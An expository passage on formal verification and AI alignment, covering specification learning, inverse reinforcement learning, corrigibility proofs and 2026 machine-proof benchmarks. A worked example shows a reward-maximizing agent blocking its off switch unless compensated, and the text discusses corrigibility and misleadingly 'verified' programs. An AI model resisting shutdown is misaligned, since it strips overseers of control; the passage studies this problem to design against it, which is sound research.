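Nobody has to write out *V* to state this theorem. Statisticians can similarly prove that a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters will come within about three percentage points of the true result 95 percent of the time, whatever that result is. But this guarantee assumes that the voters really were chosen at random and answered honestly, and Russell's theorem would likewise need assumptions about how people's behavior reveals what they want. If people often act against their own preferences, a machine could satisfy the theorem's other conditions and still learn the wrong *V*. Russell acknowledged this limit, writing that proofs concern imaginary worlds and that engineers have to judge how well those worlds match the real one.

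The theorem also allows some failure, and how much is tolerable depends on the system. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a bad result is acceptable for a film recommendation but not for a machine that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky had argued that designers should not rely on guessing such numbers, and that code should never hurt its users, whatever the true values are.

### Dougherty's three cases

Quinn Dougherty, who had written small mathematical programs in the proof assistant Coq, examined in 2021 whether an expert in formal verification could do much to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. He distinguished three possibilities:

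- *Formally specifiable safety*: people will write down what a safe AI is, and will also find a version that a computer can work with.
- *Informally specifiable safety*: people will write it down in mathematics or philosophy, but no computational version will be possible.
- *Nonspecifiable safety*: people will never write it down.

Dougherty admitted that the boundary between the formal and informal cases might depend on the tools available. A specification that takes ten times as much engineering effort can still be used, but a company in a hurry will probably ignore it.

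He thought Russell was aiming for the formal case, but found nothing in the book about how programmers would implement such a specification or certify that they had. He concluded that Russell's plan gave experts in formal verification nothing to do.

Dougherty also worried about adoption. He imagined researchers solving the main alignment problems in 2035 with a new training method. Companies start selling products based on it within a few years, but nobody works out how to certify them until 2043. By then, carelessly built versions run much of the economy, and the 2043 paper on certification makes no difference. Hoare's admission that the world had not suffered much from the problems his field set out to solve added to Dougherty's doubts.

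Overall, he thought there was a two-thirds to three-quarters chance that AI safety was *not* a good use of such an expert's career. One commenter, who had worked on both machine learning for verification and alignment, thought most people with the right skills would do more good by working on alignment directly. Dougherty did think smaller proofs could be worth having, such as a proof that a city's traffic system never turns every light green at once, even if nobody can prove that the city's AI is safe in general.

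In his summary of the post for the Alignment Newsletter, which he edited, Shah wrote that formal verification applies only to the first of the three cases, and that nobody seemed to expect this case in practice. He included the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley, whose work he placed in the informal case. Informal work can still involve a great deal of mathematics, but its theorems are about an idealized agent, and no program checks that a real system matches that agent.

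### Holtman's small steps

Koen Holtman disagreed with nearly all of this. He had worked on formal methods in Eindhoven in the 1990s and then spent years in industry. He later took up AI safety as an independent researcher, partly because he thought formal methods were unusually well suited to its open problems.

In late 2021 Holtman argued the point with another alignment researcher who knew formal methods. The other researcher compared specifying alignment to proving P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. Holtman answered that it would be useless to try to specify all human goals and morality in one step. He said researchers should instead specify useful safety properties one at a time and construct systems that provably have them.

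Holtman proposed writing a program and its proof together, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra recommended, rather than checking millions of lines of finished code. The programmer can then often work out what code to write from the next line of the proof. Holtman saw clearer thinking about the design as the main benefit.

Stuart Armstrong's *indifference* methods, on which Holtman built, give an example of such a property. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and 0 if somebody presses its off switch first, and there is a 50 percent chance of this. The agent can block the switch, but it loses 1 point by doing so.

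| Design | Leave the switch alone | Block the switch |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| 10 points if switched off | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Without compensation, the agent blocks the switch. If it receives 10 points for being switched off, it gains nothing by blocking the switch, and the same calculation works for any probability. The proof doesn't involve human values or show that the agent's task is a good one, and it doesn't give the agent a reason to repair the switch if it breaks. Somebody would have to specify and prove that separately.

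Holtman listed more than a dozen works that he thought had made progress of this sort, several of them his own. He acknowledged that some had clarified problems without solving them. One was a 2015 MIRI paper on *corrigibility*, the property of letting people correct or shut down an agent, which defined useful safety properties and reported a failed attempt to design an agent that satisfied them.

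His opponent doubted that the approach would scale. He pointed out that programs for distributed computing are often shorter than a student's second or third project, yet even experts find them extremely hard to prove correct. Holtman replied that learning algorithms are short too, and that researchers can describe one in a few lines of pseudocode.

This reply works for the learning algorithm, but a trained network contains an enormous number of parameters that nobody wrote. Holtman's theorems assume an agent that maximizes a given function. They hold whichever learning method the designers use, but the assumption is false if training produces a network that pursues something else. Another participant in these debates made much the same objection. He expected any plan to prove corrigibility to fail for a system such as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and did not think proofs about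 simpler approximations could give reliable guarantees about large models.

### When proof became too strict

Christiano's organization, ARC, eventually gave up on provable guarantees for large networks, mainly because of what a proof requires rather than the difficulty of specification. In June 2024, its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* called such guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal because a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that don't meaningfully affect what the network does.

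Suppose a network's output is 5 plus the sum of 100 small side effects, each between −0.1 and 0.1, and engineers want to prove that the output is positive. A proof that uses only these ranges has to allow for all 100 side effects being −0.1, which gives 5 − 10 = −5, so it fails. But if the side effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel. Their sum will typically be within about 0.6 of zero, and the output will almost never be negative.

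ARC wanted to make the second kind of argument systematic. It calls the result a *heuristic explanation*, which assumes that things are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but a tenth is the obvious estimate. But a heuristic explanation can be wrong. If training had arranged the 100 side effects to push in the same direction on one rare input, the estimate would not account for this unless someone had found the pattern.

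A later account of ARC's research describes the plan as estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe and training the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This relaxes the standard of proof, but somebody still has to say what counts as a catastrophe. A comment on *Why theorems? A brief defence* made the same distinction with an example. The commenter would happily switch on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, although nobody had proved the conjecture, and thought that finding the right theorem about safety would probably be harder than proving it.

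Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* in October 2024, when proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" had revived interest in proof. He considered verification one important approach among several and objected mainly to exaggerated claims about how much it could solve.

### Did the skeptics answer the right proposal?

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry asked for specifications of whole systems, such as a rule about how close a car may come to an obstacle, but they never proposed to formalize everything people value. Much of the skepticism was about something closer to that larger task. Muehlhauser wrote about capturing "everything we care about", Shah about specifying what people want, and Dougherty about defining safety for an arbitrary system that pursues goals. Holtman's opponent also started from the larger task. None of these arguments shows that a rule about the distance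 between cars is hard to write or not worth proving.

But it would be unfair to accuse the skeptics of inventing a position to attack. Muehlhauser wrote three years before the Berkeley program began, and was correcting a misunderstanding about MIRI. Dougherty was asking about existential catastrophe, which a proof about one car does not address. And when Holtman told his opponent to specify only limited properties, the opponent replied that useful ones were incredibly hard to specify for such an advanced system, and asked for counterexamples.

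Christiano came closest to answering a modest proposal. He needed only to rule out catastrophes, and he doubted that people had to spell out their values in detail. But the verification papers he gave as examples were about neural networks, and he did not discuss specifying the larger system around them.

It is also hard to find anyone who defended the strongest position. A participant in the LessWrong discussion about proof searched that site and Arbital, a related reference site, and found no serious proposal to formalize and prove the statement "running this AI system will be beneficial", though he did find claims about narrower properties, such as stable self-modification. He thought that formalizing that statement would itself be informal and error-prone, and that researchers might gain as much confidence by looking for flaws in the design directly and proving narrower statements where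 they could.

*Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* gives the best reason for optimism about using narrower statements against a very capable system, because it points out that a proof can forbid an outcome without anyone having to list the ways of reaching it. If engineers prove that an assistant can never spend more than $100 from its owner's account, the proof covers tricks that no human would have thought of, as long as its assumptions about the bank and the computer are true. It does not stop the assistant from persuading its owner to spend the money.

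## Can a specification be learned instead of written?

A specification can be learned in part. A program can infer missing details from evidence, but a person still has to decide what kind of specification to look for and how to interpret the evidence. Verification researchers developed *specification mining*, which infers a likely formal specification from recorded behavior. Alignment researchers turned to *inverse reinforcement learning*, which uses a person's behavior to infer the reward function they appear to pursue.

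### Fitting a formula to recorded runs

Specification mining often starts from a template, which is a formula with a number missing. For the car that keeps its distance, the template could be

$$\square\ \mathrm{dist}(\mathit{vehicle}, \mathit{obstacle}) \ge d$$

with *d* unknown. Suppose engineers record three runs, in which the car's smallest distance from an obstacle is 2.1, 3.4 and 2.7 meters. The formula is true of all three runs for any *d* up to 2.1. A mining tool chooses *d* = 2.1, the tightest fit, because a smaller number would be less informative. Nobody learns much from being told that a car never exceeds 500 miles per hour.

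Three runs are not many, so the tool described in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) then searches a simulation for a run that breaks the fitted formula. If it finds one in which the car comes within 1.6 meters, it adds that run and fits again, which gives *d* = 1.6. It stops when the search finds nothing. For complex models, no search is guaranteed to find every violation, so finding none does not prove the formula. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos, 2015) notes the same limit in its own method, which can guarantee that a value of *d* fails but not that a value holds.

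If a car that must stay 2 meters away comes within 1.6 meters, ordinary verification counts the run as a failure by the car. Mining instead loosens the formula until it allows the run. The tightest fit therefore describes what the car did rather than what it should do. If the car scrapes a parked van in one of the runs, the tool will report a minimum distance of *d* = 0.

Such a record is still useful. Jin and colleagues at Toyota and Berkeley, including Seshia, had encountered requirements in the car industry as vague as "better fuel-efficiency" and "resistance to turbulence". Old controllers often had no written requirements. A mined formula tells engineers how an old controller behaves, and they can then check whether a new version still behaves that way. Mining can also expose bugs. In an industrial model of a diesel engine's air system, the method found behavior that a designer confirmed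 was a bug, a judgment the method could not make itself.

Templates with two unknown numbers may have several tightest fits. Suppose a car gains 5 miles per hour every second, and the template is "speed never exceeds π during the first τ seconds". Both "40 miles per hour during the first 8 seconds" and "100 miles per hour during the first 20 seconds" fit exactly. The fit that Jin and colleagues' tool returns depends on which number the user asks it to tighten first.

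*Template-free* methods infer the structure of the formula as well as its numbers. *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (2024) also distinguishes between methods that learn from labeled runs and methods that learn from unlabeled ones. Labels can add a judgment that the recordings lack. If somebody marks the 2.1-meter run as too close and the other two as fine, the data support a *d* above 2.1 and no higher than 2.7. The tool has then learned something about what the car should do, but only because a person labeled the runs.

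### Turning a requirement into a score

A search for violations works better if it can tell when it is getting close. Passing an obstacle at 2.1 meters and at 3.4 meters both satisfy a 2-meter rule, but the first run is much nearer to breaking it. The score mentioned earlier, called the *quantitative reading* of the formula, captures this difference:

$$\rho = \min_{t}\ \big(\mathrm{dist}(t) - d\big)$$

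The score ρ (rho) is the smallest margin at any time *t* during the run. With *d* = 2, the three recorded runs score 0.1, 1.4 and 0.7. The tightest fit is the value of *d* at which the lowest of the three scores is zero.

More complicated formulas get their scores from their parts:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| *x* is at least *c* | *x* − *c* |
| Not *A* | The score of *A* with its sign reversed |
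| *A* and *B* | The lower of the two scores |
| Always *A* | The lowest score of *A* over time |
| Eventually *A* | The highest score of *A* over time |

The search for violations becomes a search for inputs that push the score below zero, which ordinary optimization methods can attempt.

The score also requires choices that the yes-or-no formula did not. One of Jin and colleagues' examples requires that a car never exceed 120 miles per hour and that its engine never exceed 4,500 revolutions per minute. If the highest values in a run are 110 and 4,495, the margins are 10 and 5, and the engine's smaller margin determines the score. But 5 revolutions per minute is about 0.1% of the engine's limit, while 10 miles per hour is about 8% of the car's. Their software lets engineers weight each condition to correct for this difference in scale. The weights affect how runs rank against each other but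 not whether a run passes.

Seshia and colleagues recommended quantitative logics because a score like ρ connects the formulas of formal methods with the rewards of machine learning. A learning system that uses ρ as its reward will try to increase the margin as far as it can, which is how the car told to maximize its distance ended up in an empty field.

### Inferring what somebody wants

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to recover a reward function from behavior that is optimal for it. Suppose a driver regularly takes a quiet, free 10-minute route instead of a busy 15-minute toll route. Being in a hurry, disliking tolls or enjoying the quiet would each explain the choice.

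For a single choice like this, a reward function explains the behavior whenever it gives the chosen road at least as much reward as the other. Ng and Russell found a similar condition for long sequences of choices. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it as follows, for every available action *a*:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ \ge\ 0$$

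*R* lists the reward for each state of the world. $P_\pi$ describes where the person's usual choices lead, and $P_a$ where action *a* leads. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The inverse matrix adds up the discounted reward the person can expect by behaving as usual. The condition therefore means that the person never gains by trying *a* once and then going back to their usual choices.

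If every reward in *R* is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds, whatever the person did. Any behavior is optimal for someone who cares about nothing. Ng and Russell called this abundance of solutions *degeneracy*. They chose among the solutions with rules of thumb, such as preferring a reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by a wide margin. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also favored rewards that are zero in most states. These rules exclude silly answers, but they may miss a driver's real reasons, which need not be the simplest ones.

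Amin and Singh showed that some of the ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behavior as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because subtracting the same number from every reward and dividing by 3 does not change which choices are best. Other ambiguity matters, and more experiments can reduce it. If the quick road starts charging the toll and the driver still takes it, avoiding tolls was probably not the main reason. They proved that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment freely needs only a small number of experiments to learn everything that behavior can reveal. They assumed that the person always acts optimally, and even then no experiment can rule out the possibility that every reward is zero. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch later showed how to resolve the ambiguity in a model where choices are partly random, using demonstrations from sufficiently different environments.

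Verification researchers were also interested in inverse reinforcement learning, but for a different input to the proof. Seshia and colleagues discussed using it to model human drivers, who belong to the environment model *E*, so a mistake about what another driver wants would make an assumption of the proof false. Alignment researchers wanted to use it to learn the objective, where a mistake about what the user wants gives the machine the wrong goal.

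### A game with an uncertain machine

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in the plan of inferring people's reward from their behavior and giving it to a robot. First, a robot that watched somebody make coffee every morning would end up wanting coffee itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, people who know a robot is watching may teach it, explain things or show it where the spare filters are. Standard inverse reinforcement learning does not account for this, because it assumes that people do the task as efficiently as they can.

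"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ (theta). The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only probabilities for its possible values. The robot has a reason to learn what the human wants, since it cannot earn much reward otherwise, and the human has a reason to teach it.

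In their example, the human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes that the human acts without regard to teaching:

| The human makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
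|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Two staples are the better choice for a human working alone, but the robot would infer from that choice that the human strongly prefers staples. The human does better by giving up 0.02 to show that the two items are worth nearly the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach.

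They also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward parameters. In one condition the simulated human went straight for the most reward, and in the other it chose a route that would teach the robot more. The robot did better after the instructive routes on all three measures, whether the reward depended on 3 features or 10. But the simulated humans knew how the robot learned, and real people may be worse teachers. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve the game and relaxed its assumption that the human is rational.

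The robot's uncertainty covers only the rewards that its designers included. If the human in the office also minds how much steel the robot uses, no value of θ can express this, and the robot may become confident about θ without considering steel. The set of possible rewards limits what the robot can learn, just as a template limits specification mining.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted designers to stop putting a fixed purpose into machines and instead build "machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". They still wanted a proof, but one about how the machine learns its objective.

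### Researchers from both sides

Some of the same people worked on both kinds of learning. Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia wrote *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, and Anca Dragan had worked on the cooperative game. The four then wrote *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) together. They started from the fact that people find it hard to demonstrate some behaviors, such as an aggressive driving maneuver, or to say how much reward they deserve, but easier to say which of two trajectories is better.

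Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so the choice of question matters. Suppose a car's reward is the number of seconds it saves plus *w* times its clearance in meters, and *w* lies somewhere between 0 and 8. The system shows a person two trajectories, one of which saves 4 seconds but passes 1 meter closer to another car. The person will prefer the faster one if their *w* is below 4 and the other if it is above 4, so either answer halves the range. Ten questions that each halve the range would narrow it to less than 0.01, if the person never made a mistake. If the faster trajectory saved 100 seconds instead, the answer would provide no information, because everyone with a *w* between 0 and 8 would choose it.

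Sadigh and colleagues did this with several weights at once, choosing each pair of trajectories to rule out as much as possible of the remaining space of weights. The system created new trajectories that obeyed the car's dynamics and included other moving cars. In a driving simulation, it approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or could not create new ones. The researchers also proved a limit on the number of rounds it would need and tested it with real people.

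*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses the idea of inverse reinforcement learning to infer a logical formula instead of a reward. Seshia was again one of the researchers.

They first showed how a learned reward can go wrong. In a small grid world, a robot has to reach a charging tile without touching lava. A reward function learned from demonstrations led it safely to a charger. When they removed one charging tile from the map, the path that earned the most reward ran through the lava. The function had discouraged lava enough to keep the robot out of it on the original map, but on the new map the benefit of reaching a nearer charger outweighed that. Under the formula "never touch lava", a path through lava is a violation whatever charger it reaches.

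In the main experiment, the robot already had that rule and the goal of recharging. A person gave five demonstrations to teach it another rule: after stepping in water, it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. The program considered 930 candidate formulas, built from the four tile colors and a few logical words. It preferred formulas that the demonstrations satisfied much more often than random movement would. For a formula that all the demonstrations satisfy, the score for each demonstration is

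$$\ln(1/q)$$

where *q* is the chance that random movement satisfies the formula. A rule that random movement satisfies half the time scores 0.69, and one that it satisfies once in a hundred tries scores 4.6. A rule that permits everything has *q* = 1 and scores 0, so the logical equivalent of zero reward drops out.

This score creates the opposite danger, because it can favor a rule that is too narrow. The rule "follow exactly one of these five routes" would score higher than the intended one, because random movement would almost never satisfy it. The program could not choose that rule because the 930 candidates did not include it. As with the car's minimum distance, choosing the tightest fit is sensible only if somebody has first chosen a sensible set of formulas.

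The program took about 95 seconds and found the exact rule intended. It calculated *q* for only 172 candidates, about 18 percent of them. Because the result was a formula, the researchers could join it to the robot's existing rules with the word "and", whereas adding two rewards would have meant deciding how many points of one are worth a point of the other. This was a single test in a toy world, where the robot could recognize every color and the intended rule was among the candidates. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) made a related calculation practical for longer demonstrations, and *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) dealt with very large or infinite sets of candidates.

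### Translating from English

People can now also describe a requirement in ordinary words and have a language model write the formula. This avoids the main weakness of mining, since people can describe what a system should do even if no system has ever done it. But the translation can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss.

Suppose an engineer writes, "When the alarm sounds, the car must stop within two seconds." A reasonable translation is

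$$\square\,\big(\mathit{alarm} \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,2]}\ \mathit{speed} = 0\big)$$

where the diamond means "at some moment in this interval". A car that stops after 1.5 seconds and drives off again a tenth of a second later satisfies the formula. If the engineer wanted the car to stay put until the alarm ended, the formula is too weak, even though it follows the sentence closely. The sentence itself left this out, and a model has to guess or ask.

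For the same reason, a measured error rate can be misleading. A test that compares the model's formulas with reference formulas measures agreement with whoever wrote the references. If they also forgot to say that the car must stay put, the weak formula counts as correct. Translating the formula back into English can also miss the omission, because "the car stops within two seconds of the alarm" will look fine to the engineer who wrote nearly the same words.

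It is probably more useful to show the engineer a run in which the car stops and immediately drives off, and ask whether that is acceptable. Sadigh and colleagues used this kind of question to learn rewards. The engineer can answer it without reading temporal logic.

### What a proof against a learned specification is worth

A learned formula may differ from what people want because of the data, the template or the assumptions about human behavior.

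A proof that a system satisfies a mined specification can be circular. If the formula came from the car's own runs, proving that the same car satisfies it mostly confirms that the recordings were representative. The proof is more useful after the car changes, because it then shows that the new version keeps a property of the old one. Seshia and colleagues suggested mining specifications only for the car's learned parts, where a "likely specification" would be enough for testing.

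Errors in the template are harder to detect, because better data do not remove them. A thousand careful runs will give a very good estimate of *d* but no information about how hard the car brakes, and a proof about the fitted formula will cover only distance.

The assumptions about people may be the weakest part of inverse reinforcement learning. The usual models treat people as optimal, or as optimal with some random mistakes. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that even very small errors in such a model can make the inferred reward unreliable.

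The discount factor γ is an example. Suppose a reward function adds 900 points for entering a room and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If γ is 0.90, the later penalty counts as 900 and the two cancel, so an algorithm that assumes γ = 0.90 cannot distinguish this function from one that omits both. If the person's real γ is 0.91, the penalty counts as 910, and a visit seems to lose 10 points. A person who values the visit at 1 point would then appear to dislike it.

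Larger payments would make the error larger, however close the two values of γ are. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all possible behavior identically, to 1, when they are opposites. They proved that the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if there is any error in γ or in the model of what actions lead to. An error about how random the person's choices are does not have this effect.

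These results are about guarantees, but an algorithm may do much better in a typical case. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the problem, provided the true reward stays in the set. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they also cite experiments in which a more accurate model of human behavior led to smaller errors in the inferred reward.

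The same paper describes a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on learning both the reward and the model of human behavior from one set of observations. They showed that a preference for simple explanations does not lead to the right answer. Somebody who loses a game of chess may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose, and the moves fit both explanations. People decide between the two using background knowledge about chess players, which a learning system would also need. Christiano's proposal to use a trained model of the overseer as the specification depends on the same kind of knowledge.

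Engineers can make a proof depend less on a single inferred value. If comparisons have narrowed *w* to between 3.9 and 4.1, they can try to prove that a plan is acceptable for every value in that range. Such a proof covers the measured uncertainty in *w*, but not anything that *w* leaves out.

A person can also read a short learned formula and disagree with it. An engineer who sees "distance is always at least 2.1 meters" can decide that 2.1 meters is too close, change the number to 3 and run the verifier again. The proof will then cover a requirement that somebody chose. A reward stored in the parameters of a large neural network usually has no single number to correct.

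## What happened to the disagreement once machines could write proofs?

Verified software was rare before 2023, partly because people had to write most of the proofs themselves. Language models can now write many of them, which provides a rough way to test the old disagreement. If proving was the main obstacle to verification, automated proving should have removed it. If the main obstacle was specification, automation should help a great deal when somebody already knows exactly what to prove, and much less otherwise. The evidence up to late 2026 points more toward specification, though most of it comes from mathematics and ordinary software.

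### What Tegmark and Omohundro expected

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed building powerful computers that can only run programs carrying a proof of their own safety. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had co-written the 2015 paper that called for research on both verification and validity. He and Steve Omohundro divided the work into four steps:

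1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge the program needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

AI already did the first step better than people for many tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep doing the second, with AI helping to make sure they left nothing out. They thought the third and fourth steps were the hard ones at the time, and hoped AI would soon take them over. In 2019, Kohli had ranked the difficulties in the opposite order.

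Their plan lets AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checker for one large library of mathematics is only 300 lines long.

They suggested starting with easy specifications and leaving requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" for later. One example they considered quite easy to write formally is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Proving this would be well worth doing, since it would rule out every break-in that exploits a bug. But it wouldn't rule out break-ins with a stolen password, because the thief would have valid credentials.

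They also argued that proof is the only path to controllable AI. Kurt Gödel proved that any statement that is true in all models has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be a way to violate that property, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This is a reason to prove each property that somebody has stated, but it does not help with the stolen password, where the property holds and the owner still loses the data.

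### Vericoding

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues measured how well language models could do Tegmark and Omohundro's last two steps. *Vericoding* means giving a model a formal specification and having it write the code and the proof. The name contrasts with *vibe coding*, in which a person describes a program in ordinary words and accepts whatever the model writes. Tegmark was one of the researchers, as was Quinn Dougherty, who in 2021 had doubted that experts in formal verification could do much about existential risk.

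One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, which the program stores as lists of digits with the smallest first, so that [1, 1] means 3 and [0, 0, 1] means 4. The specification requires the output to contain only zeros and ones and to stand for the sum of the inputs. A model then has to write an addition program and prove that it does this for every pair of inputs. (The specification also permits useless zeros at the end, as in [0, 0, 1, 0, 0], which is probably harmless.)

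The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. Bursuc and colleagues reported the share of tasks that at least one of nine models solved, which is higher than any single model's score:

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

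Dafny and Verus search for much of the proof automatically, while in Lean the model has to supply the steps. Bursuc and colleagues also suspected that models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics and had seen little Verus code.

Tegmark and Omohundro had imagined that people would write the specifications. In this study, language models produced many of them by translating from another verification language or from a program's documentation. The team inspected a small random sample of the successful solutions and found that roughly 9 percent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 percent had poorly translated ones. So in about a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the original task was meant to require. The proofs were still valid, and where a specification was weak enough to allow a trivial program, the models correctly supplied one.

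### Scores with a supplied specification

Machines have become much better at proving since then. An older test, DafnyBench, contains 782 finished programs, and a model only has to supply the hints that Dafny needs to verify them. According to Bursuc and colleagues, the best model succeeded on 68 percent of the programs in June 2024 and 89 percent a little over a year later. In *AxDafny* (2026), a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 725 of them, or 93 percent.

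Models are also nearing the maximum score on harder tests. VeriSoftBench has 500 proofs from real verification projects that a model must complete in Lean. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that coding agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 proofs in a subset of 100. The agents in that study did not attempt the other 400, which may be harder.

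In August 2026, AI agents still had difficulty with whole software projects, even when a person had written the specifications. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 projects with a total of 2,705 specifications and asked them to write all the code and proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects. Every agent tested failed on the same ten, mostly because the specifications tied several modules together and the agents tried to prove each one separately.

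An example from *Vero* shows why a project needs so many specifications. One specification requires that a new bank account have a balance of zero. A program that deletes every other account whenever it creates a new one would satisfy this, so the project also needs specifications for what must stay the same.

Ye and colleagues also let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy. This realizability check would have caught the error in the student's second attempt at specifying sorting, and it exposed several errors that the human reviewers had missed. Machine-written proofs can therefore improve specifications as well as programs, at least when the mistake is a contradiction. The check does not detect a specification that is too weak, because a program can still satisfy it.

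### Two theorems with agreed statements

The most impressive proofs of 2026 were in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic released a version that a computer can check from beginning to end. Dozens of copies of its model Claude wrote it in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

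A month later, Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments.

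In both cases mathematicians had agreed on the statement long before anyone tried to prove it by machine. Fermat wrote down his Last Theorem around 1637. Its statement didn't have to change to meet anyone's needs, and once the proof was finished, the job was done. Few software projects start with such a settled statement of what to prove, and customers can change their minds about what they want.

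Even so, somebody has to write the agreed statement in Lean, and this can go wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \ \Rightarrow\ a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

In Lean the natural numbers ℕ include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly safe, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would reveal the mistake. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If it covered only exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a proof of it, but that case is so much easier that Fermat proved it himself. To guard against such mistakes, Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, a library of Lean mathematics that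 human experts check carefully.

Axiom had no such reference for its whole statement. The classification says that every finite simple group is on a list that includes 26 exceptional groups, most of which Mathlib does not yet define. According to Xena, the definitions that matter are about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the exceptional groups carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's agents proved the theorem, and this is quite good evidence against one kind of error. If the code defined an exceptional group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a faulty definition that let in groups that do not belong would make the theorem easier to prove.

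Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, has a similar warning on its front page. Lean has checked the code, but people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals.

### Verified programs that prove very little

Software often has no agreed statement of what to prove, so a high verification score may mean very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt a published system that writes Dafny programs and translates them into Python. On a standard set of simple programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the system's programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 percent had no *postcondition*, the part of a specification that defines what the output must be. Dafny had proved that the programs were well formed and would eventually finish, but usually nothing about whether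 they gave the right answer.

The system was working as designed, since the examples in its instructions had no postconditions either. But the score was misleading, because a reader who sees "99.1 percent verified" will naturally assume that someone has verified the answers.

Requiring a postcondition helps only if it is a good one. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification has a condition called "MaxCorrect" that requires only that the output be at least zero, so a program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] satisfies it.

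One system rejects any program whose proof doesn't refer to a separate specification. Of the programs that passed, 11 to 15 percent still failed hidden tests, depending on the set of tasks. Weak specifications probably caused many of these failures, though errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny could explain some.

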